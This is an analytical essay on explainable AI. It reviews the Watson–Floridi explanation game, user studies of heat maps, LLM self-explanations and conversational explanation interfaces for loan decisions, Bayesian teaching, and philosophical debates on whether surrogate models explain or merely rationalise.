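A refused loan applicant usually lacks the time and expert help that a court has when it examines a lender's explanation. Yet Watson and Floridi's game requires her to start with a contrast, hypotheses, probabilities and utilities, and to reason from them without error. *The Explanation Game* raises the objection that someone so well equipped might have little trouble understanding a black box.

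### Is Alice too ideal?

Watson and Floridi reply that idealisation is normal in science, as with physicists' frictionless planes and geneticists' infinite populations. An applicant who suspects discrimination already knows her contrast and her options, and she can start with vague beliefs and refine them each round. They add that Alice could be a team of people and machines, so there is no reason to limit her to what one person can work out alone.

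Frictionless planes are useful partly because physicists can measure friction and add it back in. The first reply therefore needs evidence about how real people differ from Alice and whether Bob can predict those differences. The second reply suits a regulator with staff and software better than an applicant reading a letter at home, who would still have to decide whether to believe any software that helped her.

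### Predicting a model from its explanations

Studies that compare explanation methods often can't show whether people did better because one method was more accurate or because its pictures were easier to read. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the explanations' accuracy. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had actually built the curves so that one short stretch contained a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The rest of the curve had similar bumps, so participants needed a heat map to find the stretch that mattered.

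Each participant predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Guessing would score 50% on average.

| Overlap between heat map and correct stretch | Participants | Average test score | Named the rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 59% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | – |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 40% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 37% |

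The average score was 69.0%, but participants were split. With fully accurate heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% lowered the average by 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret.

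An accurate explanation of a very simple rule therefore failed to help many educated adults. Every group saw heat maps, so the experiment can't show whether the inaccurate ones had no effect or drew attention away from the right place.

People's sense of understanding fell much less than their scores. With the worst heat maps, more than a third still agreed that they understood the AI. Averaged over the four groups, no self-rating correlated with test scores above 0.24. This supports Watson and Floridi's decision to measure Alice's predictions instead of asking her whether she understands. It also counts against Cope and McBurney's definition, which multiplies understanding by a self-report.

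Written explanations can also widen the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract presents it as a consistent improvement. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

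Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to predict an answer and people had to guess. But the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. This is a problem for the idea that Alice could be partly software, because an explanation that works for the software may not work for the person who relies on it.

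### Deciding with a model's advice

An explanation might help someone make better decisions even if she can't predict what the model will do. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

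One group received only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and answers to what-if questions. They used a dashboard, a menu-based chat, a similar chat that steered them towards the features they had relied on themselves, or a free-form chat with an agent built on GPT-4.

| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the advice | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Minutes |
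|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All four groups with explanations followed the advice more often and were significantly worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. This over-reliance was worst with the GPT-4 agent, even though that group spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group without explanations.

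The rates in the fourth and fifth columns are rough, because the averages imply that people initially disagreed with the AI on only about three of the ten applications. Following the AI's advice every time would have scored 70%, more than any group achieved, so relying on it heavily was defensible. But to do better than the AI, people have to recognise when it is wrong, and the explanations did not help them with that.

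The abstract reports that participants understood the AI better with the chat than with the dashboard, but the hypothesis test found no significant difference. On the one objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. That measure is imperfect because it compared the features participants said had influenced their own decisions with those that SHAP ranked highest. A participant could know what the AI relied on and sensibly rely on something else.

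Explanations don't always cause over-reliance, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. When people predicted incomes and re-arrests, analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their over-reliance or their accuracy. Baer and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance.

### Modelling what a person will infer

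Two people can draw different conclusions from the same explanation. Zhong's (2026) *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations are produced, distinguishes the analyst's interpretation of a model from the recipient's interpretation of what the analyst tells her. Zhong writes that whether the recipient understands what the analyst tells her is "an empirical question". In Bayesian teaching, the explainer predicts how the recipient would interpret an explanation before choosing what to show her.

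*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the four parts of the theory:

- the target Θ, which is what the recipient should come to believe
- the explanation x
- the learner model P_L(Θ | x), which predicts how strongly she will believe Θ after seeing x
- the teacher model P_T(x | Θ), which gives the probability of choosing x in order to teach Θ.

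In its standard form, the teacher favours explanations that lead the learner to the target:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′),

where the sum covers every explanation x′ available, and P(x) is how likely the teacher would be to choose x without considering the learner.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with high income or high savings. Alice would require both herself, and she assumes the lender does too. She gives "both" a probability of 0.7, and "either", "income alone" and "savings alone" 0.1 each. Bob can show her one past decision, and has no other reason to prefer one decision over another.

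| Past applicant | Decision | Rules that fit | Alice's belief in "either" | Probability that Bob shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low savings | Approve | Either, income alone | 0.5 | 5/12 |
| Low income, high savings | Approve | Either, savings alone | 0.5 | 5/12 |
| Both high | Approve | All four | 0.1 | 1/12 |
| Both low | Refuse | All four | 0.1 | 1/12 |

The last two decisions are as true as the first two, but Alice learns nothing from them. If Bob can show her two decisions, the first two together leave "either" as the only possible rule.

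Bob's choice depends on his model of Alice, which may be wrong. If he wrongly thinks she has already ruled out "savings alone", he will expect the second applicant to convince her completely, but her belief will reach only 0.5.

Alice updates perfectly in this example, but the theory doesn't require her to. The learner model can describe any pattern of inference, including a biased one, so it is one way to include imperfect reasoning in Watson and Floridi's idealised game.

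*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) tested the approach on image classification. Without explanations, participants expected the AI to classify images as they would themselves. The readers who saw only a few words from each text probably made a similar assumption when they worked out their own answer instead of predicting the model's. Explanations chosen by Bayesian teaching made participants less likely to assume that the AI would agree with them, and improved their predictions of its classifications. This is good evidence for taking people's starting beliefs into account, but it doesn't show that people revise those beliefs as Bayes's theorem requires.

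### Who may ask, challenge and close

Bob can also find out what Alice believes by talking to her. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, developed rules for such conversations in articles published between 2004 and 2011. One party asks for an explanation, and the other must offer one or admit that he can't. The asker then says whether she understands, and can ask again if she doesn't. The explainer can test her understanding with questions before they finish.

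For example, Alice may say she understands that either high income or high savings is enough. Bob then asks what would happen to someone with high income and low savings. If she answers that the lender would refuse, he knows he has to explain the rule again. Without this test, the conversation would end as soon as she felt she understood, and for many of Baer and colleagues' participants that would have been too early.

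| Protocol | What the recipient may do | What the explainer must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walton's dialogue | Ask, and say whether she understands | Explain, or admit that he can't | When she has shown that she understands |
| Watson–Floridi game | Ask what-if questions | Answer from the surrogate and report its error | When the scores are good enough |
| Asher and colleagues' game | Ask for or about changes, challenge | Give the model's output, or correct her list | When she accepts the explanation |
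| Menu chat of He and colleagues | Choose among five kinds of question | Show the matching explanation | When she leaves, after at least two kinds |

None of the four protocols combines a right to challenge the explainer with a final test of the recipient's understanding. The test is useful even with an explainer who has nothing to hide, though the right to challenge matters most when he does. The Watson–Floridi game comes closest to Walton's test because Bob measures how well Alice predicts the surrogate, but she can't demand that he defend it.

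### Questioning a model in ordinary language

TalkToModel is a well-known early system for such conversations. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a component that interprets the user's question, another that computes the explanation, and a chat interface. In the paper's evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would use it over existing systems to understand a disease-prediction model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures measure preference, and the later studies give good reason to separate preference from understanding.

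*SimXAI* (2026) replaces TalkToModel's conversational component. Across 30 sessions, users of the new version completed more tasks successfully, spent less time chatting and rated it higher for clarity and for keeping track of the conversation. Both versions were chats, so the study can't show whether chatting is better than reading.

Direct comparisons give mixed results. The loan study found no significant gain in accuracy from chat over a dashboard. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared a language-model assistant with a fixed set of questions and answers, and found no significant difference on any of three performance measures. These results are preliminary, and the researchers plan a larger study.

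The clearest benefit comes from a system that targets a particular mistake. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversational guidance to help people who draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, for instance by treating an explanation of one decision as a rule for everyone. Stating what the explanation covered improved comprehension, and the guidance improved it by a further 14.5% in one comparison and 22.7% in another. A chat that waits for questions may not help with such mistakes, because someone who has misread an explanation has no reason to ask about it.

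People also ask fewer questions than the theory assumes. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) studied a language model that answered questions about computer-generated plans. The average conversation had 4.3 turns, but half ended after one question and one answer. Watson and Floridi expect Alice to refine her vague beliefs over several rounds, which seems realistic only for more persistent users.

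A single session may also miss some of what makes a conversation useful. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that researchers should study explanations within the conversations in which people receive them, since a correct explanation can fail if it comes too early, too late or too bluntly. This argument is plausible and gives a reason to run new experiments, but it is not evidence that dialogue works.

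### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully accurate heat maps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Among people given slightly inaccurate heat maps, 9 of the 17 who named the rule scored below 80%. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. They caution that some participants may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words.

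A person can predict decisions correctly while holding a false belief about how they are made. Suppose a lender considers only income, and in one town the people with high income are exactly the people with high savings. A resident who thinks the lender considers only savings will predict every decision correctly. Her mistake appears only when someone asks about an applicant with high income but low savings, or the reverse.

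In Watson and Floridi's game, Alice must answer this kind of what-if question, so she has to do more than predict ordinary cases. However, she predicts the outputs of Bob's surrogate g, which may not match the target model f.

Critics accuse after-the-fact explanations of being mere rationalisations, like the respectable reasons people invent for decisions they made on other grounds. As Fleisher (2022) sets out the charge in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, a surrogate computes its outputs differently from f and sometimes gives different ones, so it can't show why f reached its decision.

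Fleisher replies by making understanding the basic concept, so that an explanation succeeds if it puts the people affected in a position to understand the decision. Scientists gain understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their subjects, so a surrogate needs neither perfect agreement with f nor a similar algorithm. This defence of idealised explanations closely resembles Watson and Floridi's defence of an idealised recipient, which appeals to the frictionless planes of physics.

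The reply shows that a surrogate can explain f, but not that any particular surrogate does. Ignoring friction is harmless when friction makes little difference to the answer. Rudin's imagined surrogate attributes a prediction to race when f used age and criminal history, so it is wrong about exactly what the defendant wants to know. Someone would have to change the defendant's recorded race or age and run f again to expose the error.

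A related complaint is that critics hold algorithms to a double standard, since people are also poor at reporting their real reasons. Watson and Floridi answer that the right tools could identify the true reasoning behind an algorithm's decision, which is rarely possible with a person. That would be a real advantage, but the tools would have to get f's reasons right, and a useful idealisation would not be enough.

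Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether something can be an explanation if nobody understands it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that it can, because adding complexity to an explanation makes it harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. By this standard, the complete formula of a hundred-layer image classifier can explain why the classifier recognised a cat. Interpretation is a further task, in which that explanation is turned into one that people can follow.

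In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) instead define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. It must state a hypothesis about what the model does and support it with evidence that the audience accepts. The formula would fail this test for Alice. SHAP's shares of −5 for income and −9 for debt would also fail, because on their own they are not a hypothesis about how f uses either input. "More debt always lowers the score" is such a hypothesis, and someone with access to f can test it.

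The definition of explanation matters for legal duties. Under Erasmus and colleagues' definition, a lender could hand over its formula and truthfully call it an explanation, so a law meant to help applicants has to require something they can understand. How much they need to understand depends on what they want to do. An applicant who hopes to qualify next year may only need to predict which changes would get her the loan. If she wants to contest the refusal, she also has to say what rule the lender applied. In Baer and colleagues' most favourable condition, 11 of the 23 best predictors could not state the rule.
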